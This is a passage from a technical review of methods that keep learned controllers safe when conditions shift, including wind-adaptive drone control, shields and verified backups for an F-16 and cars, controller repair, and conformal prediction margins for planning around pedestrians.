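$$\dot{\hat a}=-\lambda\hat a-P\phi^{\top}R^{-1}(\phi\hat a-y)+P\phi^{\top}s.$$

$P$ determines how strongly the coefficients respond and is updated in flight. $R$ reflects measurement noise, and $\lambda$ slowly pulls the coefficients back towards zero.

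Wind also causes covariate shift, because a drone tilts into the wind to hold its course. Tilt therefore indicates the wind speed in the recordings, and a network could learn to associate each tilt with the force in one wind. Its features would then be wrong when the same tilt occurred in a different wind. To prevent this, O'Connell and colleagues trained a second network to identify the wind condition from the features, and penalised the first network when the second succeeded. The penalty moves information about the wind from the features to the coefficients.

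Training used 12 minutes of flight, two in each of six steady winds of up to 6.1 m/s. The team then flew the drone in a figure of eight, 2.5 m wide, in a wind tunnel with wind speeds of up to 12.1 m/s. The table shows the mean position error in centimetres over six laps. In the test with varying wind, the wind speed averaged 8.5 m/s and rose and fell by 2.4 m/s.

| Method | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying |
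|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional feedback | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

INDI and L1 adaptive control estimate the unknown force directly, without learned features. Neural-Fly did best in every wind, including winds stronger than any in its training data. But its lead over INDI fell from 35% at 8.5 m/s to 14% at 12.1 m/s, as would be expected if the learned features fit less well that far from the training winds. Features learned on a smaller drone with a different layout worked almost as well, so the method doesn't depend on an exact match between vehicles.

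Mean error doesn't show whether a drone would have hit something. The team also used Neural-Fly to fly an 85 cm wide drone safely through 110 cm wide gates, with a minimum clearance of about 10 cm. The wind was either a constant 3.1 m/s or varied between 1.3 and 4.9 m/s, both within the range of the training data. The team flew no other method through the gates and did not report a collision rate. In a 12.1 m/s wind, Neural-Fly's mean and root-mean-square errors of 8.7 and 9.4 cm imply a standard deviation of about 3.6 cm, so the drone was probably more than 10 cm off course for part of each lap. Not all of that error would be towards the edge of a gate, but a 10 cm clearance would leave very little margin in such a wind.

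O'Connell and colleagues prove that the tracking error converges exponentially to a bounded region. The region grows with the error in the learned features, the measurement noise and the rate at which the wind changes. To guarantee 10 cm of clearance, an engineer would therefore need limits on all three, and a limit on the learned-feature error is hard to obtain for winds outside the training data.

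### L1 adaptive control cancels what the model left out

L1 adaptive control needs no learned features. It runs alongside an existing controller and treats every difference between the model and the real vehicle as a single disturbance, whether it comes from wind, a damaged propeller or a heavier load. *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that leaves the original policy unchanged.

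First, a predictor uses the nominal equations, meaning those without the disturbance, to calculate the next state $\hat x$. The measured state $x$ then gives an estimate of the disturbance,

$$\hat\sigma=-\frac{a}{e^{aT}-1}\,(\hat x-x),$$

where $T$ is the time between measurements and $a$ is a positive constant. The estimate also goes back into the predictor. Finally, a low-pass filter removes rapid fluctuations from the estimate, which are mostly sensor noise, and the controller subtracts the result from its command.

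If an upward gust of 2 N hits a hovering 1 kg drone, with $a=10$ and $T=0.002$ s, the drone is rising at 4 mm/s after one interval, while the nominal equations predict almost no upward speed. From this difference, the formula gives an acceleration of 1.96 m/s², or a force of 1.96 N, which is 98% of the gust's actual force after only 2 ms. The filter is slower. With a cut-off of 30 rad/s, the correction takes 77 ms to reach 90% of the estimate, and by then the drone has risen about 3 mm if the rotors respond immediately.

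Now suppose that the drone has to stay within 0.2 m of its planned position, and that its ordinary feedback has a position gain of 8 N/m. Without cancellation, a steady 2 N gust pushes the drone away until the feedback also reaches 2 N, which happens at

$$\frac{2\ \text{N}}{8\ \text{N/m}}=0.25\ \text{m}.$$

Without compensation, the 2 N gust displaces the drone by 0.25 m once it settles, which exceeds the 0.2 m limit. If L1 adaptive control cancels 90% of the gust, 0.2 N remains and the displacement is 0.025 m. Cancelling only 20% would leave the settled drone exactly at the limit, but a sudden gust can carry a poorly damped drone well past that point before it settles.

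Raising the position gain would also help. The drone in *L1Quad* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) has horizontal gains of 14 and 15 N/m, so a 2 N force displaces it by 13 to 14 cm. But higher gains make the drone react more strongly to noise and delay, even without wind.

Flight tests support the method. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found in *L1 Adaptive Augmentation for Geometric Tracking Control of Quadrotors* that adding L1 to a conventional controller made tracking errors five times smaller on average. The team later tested L1Quad under eleven kinds of disturbance, including a sloshing load, a chipped propeller and air from another drone, with the same settings for all of them. Tracking errors were consistently smaller than with several other controllers. This advantage can disappear in strong wind. In the wind-tunnel table, L1 was hardly better than conventional feedback at 12.1 m/s.

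### Adding L1 to a policy trained on a learned model

Changed dynamics can also cause covariate shift, because a gust may push the drone into states that were rare in the learned policy's training data. Cancelling the disturbance makes the drone respond roughly as it did in training, which also keeps it closer to the states in that data.

Cheng and colleagues tested this with PILCO, a method that fits a statistical model of a system's dynamics to data and trains a policy on the model's predictions. In one test, the policy had to swing up and balance a Pendubot, a real two-link arm with a motor only at the first joint. The team halved the motor's effectiveness, added weights or attached a rubber band. The PILCO policy alone succeeded in two of six scenarios, including the undisturbed one, and with L1 it succeeded in all six. A second policy, trained without a dynamics model, succeeded in two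 scenarios alone and five with L1. A third, trained in simulation with randomly varied masses and motor strength, succeeded in five alone and all six with L1, so varied training and cancellation can complement each other.

The PILCO policy came from a learned model, but for simplicity L1 compared the arm's motion with the motion predicted by physics equations. If it had used the learned model, it would also have treated that model's errors as disturbances. The Pendubot results do not show how well L1 would compensate for those errors in states where the model has little data.

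The drone tests were simulations, and the policy came from physics equations used in place of a learned model. When propellers lost up to half their effectiveness, or the drone's mass and inertia increased two- to fivefold, L1 kept the flight path close to the ideal one. L1 also helped in horizontal wind, but the drone still strayed noticeably from the ideal path.

### A bound on the whole distribution of states

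Wu and colleagues prove that a drone with L1Quad stays inside a tube around its planned path, as long as the disturbance and its rates of change are bounded. This assumption fails when engineers model gusts as unbounded random noise. Assuming a very large bound instead gives a tube too wide to be useful.

*L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) bounds the distribution of the vehicle's state instead of each individual path. It compares a nominal system, which behaves as the engineers' model predicts, with the true system, which also has modelling errors and random disturbances. The controller keeps the two systems' state distributions within a fixed Wasserstein distance of each other at every moment. This distance is how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. At each moment, all the distributions within this fixed distance of the nominal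 one form an ambiguity set, and the sets at successive moments form a tube.

Suppose the distance between the nominal and true distributions of position is at most 2.5 cm. Nominal and true positions can then be paired so that they differ by at most 2.5 cm on average, which means that at most a quarter of the pairs differ by more than 10 cm. If the nominal drone always keeps 10 cm more clearance than it needs, the true one breaks the constraint at any given moment with a probability of at most 25%. If the same 2.5 cm bound held for a version of the distance that averages squared differences, that probability would be at most about 6%. The bound therefore has to be much smaller than the available clearance to be useful on a real drone.

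L1-DRAC limits the shift in the distribution of states, so a planner can calculate in advance how far the true distribution may depart from the nominal one. This is almost the reverse of robust regression, in which Liu and colleagues accept that a new path will shift the distribution and trust their model less as a result. Gahlawat and colleagues consider errors in the dynamics model perhaps the most significant source of distribution shift.

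### Delay, saturation and sideways forces

A correction that arrives late opposes a force that has already changed. O'Connell and colleagues measured a combined computing and communication delay of at least 15 ms, and often 30 ms. If a gust rises and falls with angular frequency $\omega$, and a perfect correction arrives $\tau$ seconds late, the fraction of the gust that remains is

$$2\sin\!\left(\frac{\omega\tau}{2}\right).$$

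A correction that arrives 30 ms late leaves 9% of the disturbance from a gust that repeats every two seconds, and 37% from one that repeats every half second. Above about 5.6 cycles per second, the correction makes the disturbance larger. A low-pass filter removes most of these harmful rapid corrections but also delays the slower ones, which is why Wu and colleagues describe the filter's cut-off frequency as a trade-off between performance and robustness.

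The motors also have a maximum thrust. O'Connell and colleagues' drone weighs 2.6 kg and can produce a thrust of 2.2 times its weight, or about 56 N. To hover against a steady sideways force, it has to tilt while the vertical part of its thrust still supports its weight. At the limit, it tilts by 63° and opposes about 50 N, with no thrust left to climb or brake. Well before that point, a demanding manoeuvre in strong wind could require more thrust than the motors can deliver, and the drone would not make the correction its controller commanded. O'Connell and colleagues say that flight near these limits needs further research, and suggest combining Neural-Fly with a planner that accounts for the limits.

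Sideways wind is especially hard to counter because a quadrotor's rotors push only along the drone's own vertical axis. Control engineers call a force matched if the motors can oppose it directly, as with an updraught, and unmatched otherwise. The L1 controllers of Cheng and Wu estimate both kinds but cancel only the matched one, which is why the results in simulated wind were weaker and why the worked example used an upward gust. With a horizontal gust of 2 N, Wu and colleagues' drone would settle roughly 14 cm off course, because only its ordinary feedback would respond.

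O'Connell and colleagues avoid this restriction by adding the correction to the desired force before the drone calculates its tilt, both in Neural-Fly and in the L1 version they tested. The drone can then lean into a side wind, but tilting takes time. A 1 kg drone needs a tilt of about 11.5° to oppose a 2 N sideways force. If it took 0.2 seconds to reach that angle and the gust acted unopposed until then, the drone would move 4 cm, a fifth of the 0.2 m margin.

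## An F-16 controller with a learned backup policy

Unlike L1 adaptive control, which adds a correction to every command, a shield passes the controller's commands through unchanged until it classifies the vehicle's state as unsafe. It then substitutes commands from a backup controller. Xiong and colleagues warn that covariate shift can make learned controllers break safety constraints. They trained shields for simulated walking robots, a helicopter, platoons of cars and an F-16 fighter aircraft. Their method never alters the original controller, but it needs a simulator to run it in.

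The F-16 model has 16 state variables, and its controller, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, receives eight inputs. Each flight begins in a steep dive. At the midpoint of the permitted starting ranges, the aircraft is 1,050 m above the ground, flying at 158 m/s with its nose 69° below the horizon, and would hit the ground in about seven seconds if it held that course. The controller has to level the aircraft without hitting the ground, slowing below 91 m/s or breaking any of several other limits.

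### A search, a detector and a backup

The method first searches for states from which the controller fails. It takes a simulated flight that ended safely, changes one of its states slightly, and lets the controller continue from there. Each run's score is its smallest margin to any limit. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and next tries the state that looks most likely to give a lower score. For each state along a flight, the search runs 40 simulations, the first ten from random nearby states. A flight of 2,000 steps therefore takes 80,000 simulations.

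The detector is a classifier trained on these simulations to sort states into safe and unsafe. Every state in a safe run is labeled safe. In a failed run, every state after the moved one is labeled unsafe. An unsafe label means that the original controller went on to fail, although a different controller might have recovered.

The backup policy is trained with reinforcement learning in the same simulator. At each step it receives a reward of one if the detector classifies the state as safe, plus a reward for its margin to the limits. It only has to return the aircraft to a state the original controller can handle. The shield gives control back as soon as the detector classifies the state as safe again.

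The detector has to react early. If the aircraft pulls out of its 69° dive at a constant speed and 5 g, its path is an arc with a radius of $158^2/49\approx 509$ m, and it loses $509\,(1-\cos 69^\circ)\approx 330$ m before it is level. An aircraft that held the dive would drop below 330 m in just under five seconds, after which a 5 g pull-out could no longer prevent the crash.

### Results for the F-16 and other systems

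The table shows results for six of the 20 controllers that Xiong and colleagues tested. The Ant robot has four legs and the Humanoid robot has two, and both have to stay upright while moving forward.

| System | Random sampling | Guided search | Known failures prevented | Reduction in new failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 0.01% | 2.60% | 96.40% | 96.69% |
| Helicopter | 0.00% | 0.26% | 100% | 100% |
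| Four-car platoon | 0.01% | 3.82% | 100% | 94.71% |
| Eight-car platoon | 0.72% | 4.13% | 100% | 100% |
| Ant, weakest of five controllers | 0.17% | 1.26% | 82.60% | 66.20% |
| Humanoid | 0.38% | 2.00% | 91.90% | 22.93% |

"Random sampling" is the share of 40,000 randomly chosen states from which the unshielded controller broke a limit. For the F-16, it did so from about four states. At that rate, a thousand random test flights would have a 90% chance of producing no failures. "Guided search" is the share of the search's simulations that ended in a violation. The search deliberately concentrates on dangerous states, so this share isn't a crash rate.

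"Known failures prevented" is the paper's defence success rate. To measure it, the researchers started the shielded system from states in which the original controller is known to fail and counted how often the system stayed safe. Even with the shield, the weakest Ant controller fell over when started from more than one in six of these states. For "reduction in new failures", the researchers repeated the guided search on the shielded system and compared the number of unsafe states found. If the search had found 260 failures in 10,000 simulations of the unshielded F-16, it would find about nine with the shield.

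The Humanoid's shield prevented 92% of the known failures, but a new search found only 23% fewer unsafe states, probably because a shielded robot moves differently and reaches states in which the shield fails. The new search is therefore the better measure of robustness, and the F-16 shield still did well by that measure.

Shielding cost little in ordinary operation. Across the benchmarks, the average reward differed by 5.78% from that of the original controllers.

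### What the F-16 test leaves open

Xiong and colleagues changed the F-16's states only by amounts that the benchmark allows for its starting conditions, so the experiment doesn't measure a shift between training and deployment. The search may have found failures that ordinary testing missed. The walking robots had no such range, so the researchers increased the size of the disturbance until random testing found a failure for every controller. This guaranteed failures to study, but the resulting size has no connection to the disturbances a real robot would meet.

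The simulator's dynamics also stayed the same throughout. If a real F-16 carried a heavier load, a state the detector had learned to classify as safe might no longer be safe. The search can also miss failures, and the detector and the backup train only on those it finds. The paper cites covariate shift as one reason the detector's accuracy can't be guaranteed.

Even a perfect detector would not guarantee safety, because the backup may be unsafe. To test this, the researchers varied how readily the shield intervened. With the Hopper (a one-legged robot), the Humanoid, the pendulum and the car platoons, too many interventions made the system less safe. The backup had learned to return the system to states where the original controller works, and it couldn't always operate safely by itself. For the F-16 and the helicopter, more frequent intervention improved safety without reducing performance.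 A simpler design that switches to the backup whenever safety is in any doubt might therefore work as well for those two.

A shield is also specific to one controller. The researchers compared several Hopper controllers trained with different algorithms. One controller failed in 98% of the states where another failed, but the second failed in only 13% of the states where the first did. Engineers who replace a controller may therefore have to repeat the search and train a new detector.

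The shield didn't prevent 3.6% of the known F-16 failures. In some of these, the aircraft may have been in a state from which no controller could recover, and in others the detector or the backup may have made a mistake. The published figures don't separate the two causes.

### A backup controller with a proof

The Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, also pairs a complex controller with a backup. The backup is simple enough to verify, and a switching rule gives it control while the vehicle is still in a state from which the backup can provably keep it safe. The proof doesn't depend on the complex controller, so that controller can be a neural network of any size. The runtime check that Karsai and colleagues demonstrated on an F1/10 car has a similar structure.

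Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, construct the verified backup automatically. Their tool first searches for a short program that imitates the neural network. For a pendulum balanced upright, with angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, one such program outputs the command $-12.05\,\eta-5.87\,\omega$. The tool then looks for a function $E(s)$ of the state with these properties:

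- $E$ is positive in every unsafe state.
- $E$ is zero or negative in every starting state.
- $E$ never increases while the program is in control.

Together, these mean that the system can't reach an unsafe state under the program. At runtime, the shield uses the equations of motion to predict the state the network's command would produce. If $E$ is zero or negative at that state, the shield allows the command; otherwise, the program takes over. If no single program passes, the tool halves the region of starting states until one does, then fits more programs to the rest.

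For the car approaching an obstacle, the backup program could be "brake fully". With speed $v$, distance $d$ to the obstacle and a deceleration of 8 m/s² on a dry road, a suitable function is

$$E=\frac{v^2}{16}-d .$$

This is the stopping distance minus the available distance. Under full braking both shrink at the same rate, so $E$ stays constant. Suppose the car is 26 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the network's next action would hold that speed for another tenth of a second. The car would then be 24 m away and $E$ would be $25-24=1$, so the shield brakes instead and the car stops with 1 m to spare. On a wet road where the car needs 50 m to stop, the same shield would brake too late and the car would hit the obstacle. The proof would still be correct, but it assumes a road with more grip. Zhu and colleagues can include disturbances in the proof if they know upper and lower limits for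 them, but allowing for any deceleration between 4 and 8 m/s² would make the car brake much earlier on every road.

Their best-known example changes the safety limits instead of the physics. They trained a network to keep a pendulum within 90° of upright, then required it to stay within 30°, as a self-balancing scooter might need to, and tightened the limit on angular velocity. In 1,000 simulated runs without a shield, the pendulum entered the new unsafe region 41 times. With a newly verified shield it never did, and the shield replaced only 414 of five million commands. The network's inputs and the pendulum's response to commands did not change, so this is neither covariate shift nor changed dynamics.

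Other tests did change the dynamics. With 0.3 kg added to the pendulum, the unshielded network failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. Zhu and colleagues built a new shield in 581 seconds, and it prevented all of these failures. With a pendulum 15 cm longer, the network failed 76 times, and building a new shield took 483 seconds. Replacing the shield was faster than training one of the networks, which took at least 1,500 seconds. But the researchers knew exactly what had changed and gave the tool the new equations. A vehicle in service would first have to detect and estimate the extra mass.

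A further test put an obstacle in the path of a simulated self-driving car. The unshielded network failed 203 times. The new shield prevented the failures but replaced 108,320 commands, about 2% of the total. When a network keeps outputting unsafe commands, the simple backup program takes over more of the driving. In this benchmark, the program alone took about 3.5 times as long as the shielded network to settle on its course.

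Xiong and colleagues chose a learned backup partly because verified shields don't scale to complex systems. The largest system that Zhu and colleagues verified has 18 variables, while the Humanoid's controller receives 44 inputs. A verified shield can also be too cautious. In the 18-variable system, an oscillator with a filter, about a quarter of the interventions overrode decisions that were already safe.

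### Shields that revise their model

A shield could instead learn about changes during operation. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) presents one for traffic lights. An accident on a motorway can send unusual traffic onto smaller roads, where a signal controller trained on normal traffic may cause a jam. The shield reads each command from the controller and can change which direction gets the green light.

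The shield's environment model contains the probability of each next state, such as a longer queue from the north, for every current state and command. To estimate these probabilities, the method counts what happens. If $\alpha_j$ is the count for outcome $j$, the estimate is

$$\hat p_j=\frac{\alpha_j}{\sum_k\alpha_k}.$$

With two possible outcomes and a starting count of 1 for each, both have an estimated probability of 50%. If the queue grows eight times in a row, the estimate for growth rises to 9/10. The method computes a new shield from the updated model at regular intervals. To keep the computation manageable, it treats all queues above a certain length as the same and raises the cut-off when longer queues occur in practice.

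An estimate based on plain counts changes slowly once the counts are large. Suppose a car used the same rule to estimate how often roads are wet. After 990 dry stops and 10 wet ones, 30 wet stops in a row would raise the estimate only from 1% to about 4%. Giving less weight to old observations would speed this up but make the estimates noisier. A car would also have to collect its evidence without crashing, while a traffic light can gather evidence even when its decisions lead to a traffic jam.

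Pranger and colleagues also don't enforce a safety constraint. Their shield minimises a long-run average of two penalties, one for poor traffic flow and one for overriding the controller. This average can stay low despite a rare disaster if everything else goes well, so a vehicle that must never hit a wall would need a different objective.

### Tracing a violation back to the command that caused it

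When verification of a controller fails, blocking the command just before the violation is usually too late. In the car example, if the car holds 20 m/s from 26 m to 24 m away from the obstacle, it hits the obstacle two seconds later at 4 m/s, even with full braking. At ten commands a second, the mistake comes about 20 commands before the collision.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that traces failures back through earlier steps. A verifier divides the possible states into small boxes and computes which boxes the vehicle can reach at each step. When a box leads to a violation, the method looks for another command that is safe for one step. If there is none, it goes back a step and looks for commands that keep the vehicle safe for two steps, and so on. It also records regions where it has found that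 every option fails, so that later searches avoid them.

Different failures can call for different commands in the same situation. A solver therefore looks for one set of commands that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller. The result is a patch on the controller's output:

$$\pi'(x)=\pi_0(x)+\sum_{q}g_q(x)\,\Delta_q .$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original controller, $g_q(x)$ is 1 if the input lies in repaired cell $q$ and 0 otherwise, and $\Delta_q$ is the correction for that cell. Outside the repaired cells, the controller behaves exactly as before. ISAR, the repair method for the pipe-following vehicle, does not guarantee this.

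In an adaptive cruise control task, a car had to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that moved at constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved each one safe for an unlimited time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. With only the definition of a collision as input and full braking as the only alternative command, the method took 19 seconds on average and changed 12.6% of the cells. Kresse and colleagues also fine-tuned conventional networks for the same task with a method that doesn't use a verifier, but none of these networks avoided collisions in every test run.

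The Car2D example shows why such repairs are hard to interpret. The original controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible one after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The violation may have been real but too rare for 1,000 runs to reveal, like most of the F-16's failures. It may also not exist, because the verifier overestimates the reachable states. In either case, the repair makes the proof possible but doesn't establish that the car is safer than before.

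The exact patches work only for controllers that divide their inputs into a finite number of cells. Kresse and colleagues tested systems with few state variables, and their proofs rely on known equations of motion. Other methods start from a violation observed in operation. Kresse and colleagues describe one that searches for controller behaviour that would have avoided the violation, but its guarantee applies only to that event, not to every run from a region of starting states.

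### Repairing a proof around a new obstacle

A new obstacle can invalidate a safety proof even if the vehicle and its controller haven't changed. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that repairs the proof only near the obstacle. The proof uses a barrier certificate, which has the same role as $E$ but is a neural network. The method draws a box around the obstacle, keeps the old certificate outside it and finds a new one inside. It then checks that a vehicle entering or leaving the box can't move from a safe value of one certificate to an unsafe value of the other.

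The new certificate reuses all but the last layer of an earlier network. Inside the box it has the form

$$E_{\text{new}}(x)=w^{\top}\phi(T(x)),$$

where $T$ maps the new box on to an earlier region, $\phi$ is the output of the reused layers and $w$ contains the new last-layer weights. With the controller fixed, all the safety conditions are linear in $w$, so a standard linear program can solve for them in seconds.

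A new certificate can't stop a controller from hitting an obstacle, so if the linear program has no solution, the method adjusts the controller and $w$ together inside the box. If that also fails, it retrains both inside the box. In all four test systems, the first new obstacle required a change to the controller. For 15 of the 16 later obstacles, a new last layer for the certificate was enough, because the method could reuse a certificate and controller from an earlier repair. Half of the 20 repairs took 29 seconds or less, and the slowest took 932 seconds.

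Retraining the whole system succeeded within two hours in only three of the 20 cases. In those three, local repair was 17.3 times faster on average, with individual ratios between about 3 and 26. After five obstacles, the repaired systems' reward was 16.2% lower than the original controllers'. When the box's margin around the obstacle was reduced to 60% of the default, repair failed in all four systems. With larger boxes, repair took longer and often required changes to the controller.

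Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield that predicts the effects of each command and intervenes when necessary. They tested both on the same obstacles in 200 runs. The table gives the computing time for one new obstacle. The last column assumes that every shielded run takes the same computing time.

| System | Repair, once | Shielding, 200 runs | Runs before repair costs less |
|---|---|---|---|
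| B1 (small textbook system) | 68 s | 270 s | 51 |
| B2 (small textbook system) | 50 s | 102 s | 99 |
| Car on a hill | 322 s | 588 s | 110 |
| Pendulum | 932 s | 1,403 s | 133 |

With three obstacles, the shielded B1 system failed in six of the 200 runs and B2 in two, while the repaired systems had no failures. Lv and colleagues claim an advantage for repair only when obstacles stay in place. If a parked lorry is gone after 20 trips, shielding adds less overhead than repair in all four systems.

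The total also doesn't show when the computing takes place. In the B1 system, shielding adds an average of 1.3 seconds to each run, while repair takes 68 seconds to restore a valid proof. A moving car that met a new barrier would have to stop or rely on a shield until the repair finished.

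## Planning among moving obstacles whose behaviour changes

Pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles move, so a planner has to forecast their positions and keep the autonomous vehicle away from those positions. A predictor trained on recorded movements makes these forecasts, and its errors can grow when people move differently from those in the recordings.

### A margin around each forecast

Conformal prediction, which bounds a predictor's next error using its past errors, gives the planner a margin to add. Suppose a car has to stay at least $d=1$ m from pedestrians. Engineers record people crossing a road and note, for each person, the largest distance between the forecast position $\hat y_t$ and the actual position at any moment. Each crossing then counts as one calibration case. If $q$ is the resulting bound, the planner chooses the car's positions $x_t$ so that

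$$\|x_t-\hat y_t\|\;\ge\; d+q\quad\text{for every } t.$$

A pedestrian who stays within $q$ of the forecast is then always at least $d$ from the car.

Suppose the engineers recorded 99 pedestrians. The predictor was wrong by at most 0.6 m for the 90 adults. For the nine children, who change direction more often, its errors ranged from 0.7 m to 1.5 m in steps of 0.1 m. With a 90% target, the margin is the 90th smallest error, 0.6 m, so the car keeps 1.6 m away from every forecast position.

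The car then starts driving past a school, where half of the pedestrians are children. If adults and children each move as they did in the recordings, this is covariate shift, and the margin's coverage drops from about 90% to about 50%. A child who ends up 1.2 m closer to the car than forecast is 0.4 m away, which violates the car's safety constraint even though the car followed its plan exactly.

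### Weighting the recorded errors

Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues proposed a correction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). It gives each recorded case a weight $w_i=1/r(x_i)$, where $r$ is the density ratio, so cases that have become more common count for more. Let $R_i$ be the error in case $i$ and $\alpha$ the permitted miss rate, written $\delta$ in the earlier formula. The margin is the smallest $q$ for which

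$$\sum_{i:\,R_i\le q} w_i\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i+w_{\text{new}}\Big).$$

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary rule.

Children made up one eleventh of the recordings but are half of the pedestrians near the school, so each recorded child has a weight of 5.5 and each adult 0.55. The 90 adults have a total weight of 49.5, as do the nine children. If the next pedestrian is a child, their weight brings the total to 104.5, and the margin has to cover 90% of that, about 94.1. All the adults and eight of the children add up to only 93.5, so the margin also has to cover the ninth child, who has the largest recorded error, 1.5 m.

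With only two groups, the engineers could also calibrate the margin separately for adults and children, which would keep it at 0.6 m or less for adults. Weighting is more useful for inputs that vary continuously, such as walking speed.

The method assumes that the engineers know the density ratio and that prediction errors for people with the same inputs still have the same distribution. If the children near the school also run more than the recorded ones did, and running isn't among the inputs, the weights are wrong. The recordings must also include enough of the relevant cases. If only three of the 99 recorded pedestrians were children, each child would have a weight of 16.5, and a new child would account for 14% of the total weight. No finite margin could then reach 90%, so the planner couldn't pass the child at all.

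### Enlarging the margin for a bounded shift

Robust conformal prediction doesn't need a density ratio, only a limit on how far the distribution of errors has moved. One measure of this is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is at most $\rho$, a formula that Rahaman and Deshmukh give in an appendix puts the margin at the error in position

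$$\big\lceil (K+1)(1-\alpha+\rho)\big\rceil .$$

For the 99 pedestrians and $\rho=0.05$, this is the 95th smallest error, 1.1 m. A second version also allows every error to grow by up to $\varepsilon$ metres. It takes the 96th smallest error, 1.2 m, and adds $\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon=0.2$ m the margin is $1.2+0.2=1.4$ m.

When $\rho$ reaches $\alpha$, the position exceeds the number of recordings and the margin becomes infinite. Near the school, the share of children has risen by 41 percentage points, more than the 10 points that a 90% target allows.

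Shifts of this size also occur in experiments. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) measured the total variation distance in two simulated driving tasks and found values between 0.14 and 0.45. Even the runs under training conditions had distances of 0.14 and 0.16, so in every setting the robust guarantee was unavailable at a 90% target.

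When tested anyway with smaller assumed limits, the robust method covered 41% of cases on one task under training conditions, while ordinary conformal prediction covered 92%. Enlarging a margin can't by itself lower its coverage, so the size of the shift doesn't explain this gap, and the comparison is weak evidence against the robust method.

### Adjusting the margin after each miss

Both corrections so far require engineers to know something about the shift in advance. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, instead adjusts the margin according to whether the last one was large enough. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the actual error exceeded the margin at step $t$ and 0 if it didn't. The method replaces the fixed miss rate with a working value,

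$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

and calculates the next margin as if $\alpha_{t+1}$ were the permitted miss rate.

With a target of $\alpha=0.1$ and a step size of $\gamma=0.05$, a miss lowers the working value by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which matches the target of allowing one margin in ten to be too small.

Suppose the car near the school updates its margin after every pedestrian and keeps the same list of 99 errors. (In practice, the list usually includes recent errors too.) The car starts with $\alpha_1=0.1$ and a margin of 0.6 m. After the first miss, the working value is 0.055 and the margin is the 95th smallest error, 1.1 m. After a second miss in a row, the working value is 0.01 and the margin is 1.5 m. A third miss would make the working value negative, and the method would return an infinite margin until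 enough hits had raised that value again.

This feedback limits the number of misses, whatever the distribution does. Over $T$ steps,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t\;\le\;\alpha+\frac{\alpha_1+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

In the example, the last term is $3/T$, so the margin is too small for at most 13% of the first 100 pedestrians and 10.3% of the first 1,000. A smaller step size makes the margin steadier but weakens the bound. With $\gamma=0.005$, the limit for the first 100 pedestrians rises to 31%.

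Planning delays this feedback, because a planner needs forecasts several steps ahead and can't score them until those steps have passed. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) therefore keep a separate working value for each forecast length in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, which tests the method on a drone avoiding a flying frisbee. For example, a forecast made two seconds ago updates the margin for current two-second forecasts. Their guarantee covers only forecasts one step ahead. For longer forecasts, the delayed errors are a practical substitute and may be out of date if behaviour has just changed.

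### Why good coverage doesn't prevent a collision

The guarantee limits the number of misses in the long run but not when they occur. The method still uses the 0.6 m margin for the first child near the school, because it corrects the margin only after a miss. Over the first 1,000 pedestrians, the bound permits 103 misses. If 500 of the pedestrians are children and all the misses involve them, the margin fails for about one child in five, even though average coverage is almost 90%.

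A planner could use an infinite margin for nine of every ten pedestrians and no margin for the tenth, and still have long-run coverage of at least 90%. The guarantee also depends on the infinite margin, which a car already 3 m from a pedestrian can't keep.

The update also ignores how bad a miss was. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this severity-blindness, and replace $\text{err}_t$ with

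$$L_t=\text{err}_t\,(1+\beta c_t),$$

where $c_t$ runs from 0 for no constraint violation to 1 for the worst possible one, and $\beta$ sets how much severity matters. With $\beta=4$, a miss that led to a violation of severity 0.5 gives $L_t=3$ and lowers the working value by 0.145 instead of 0.045. They report fewer and less costly violations than with the ordinary update. Their method reacts more strongly after a serious violation, but the violation has already happened by then.

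### Generating calibration data for new conditions

Rahaman and Deshmukh try to set the right margin before the first miss. Their system generates artificial calibration errors to match the conditions the vehicle is in. It does this with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into samples resembling its training data. The system conditions this model on an observable quantity such as traffic density or visibility. The planner computes a margin from the generated errors and enlarges it by an estimate of how much they may differ from the real ones.

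This diffusion model generates only the forecast errors, which is much faster than generating images or whole trajectories, as most diffusion models do. Each error is divided by a typical size, and the score for a run is the largest result over all moments, forecast lengths and moving agents. A single margin therefore holds for an entire run with 90% probability, whereas the guarantee from adaptive conformal inference holds only on average over time.

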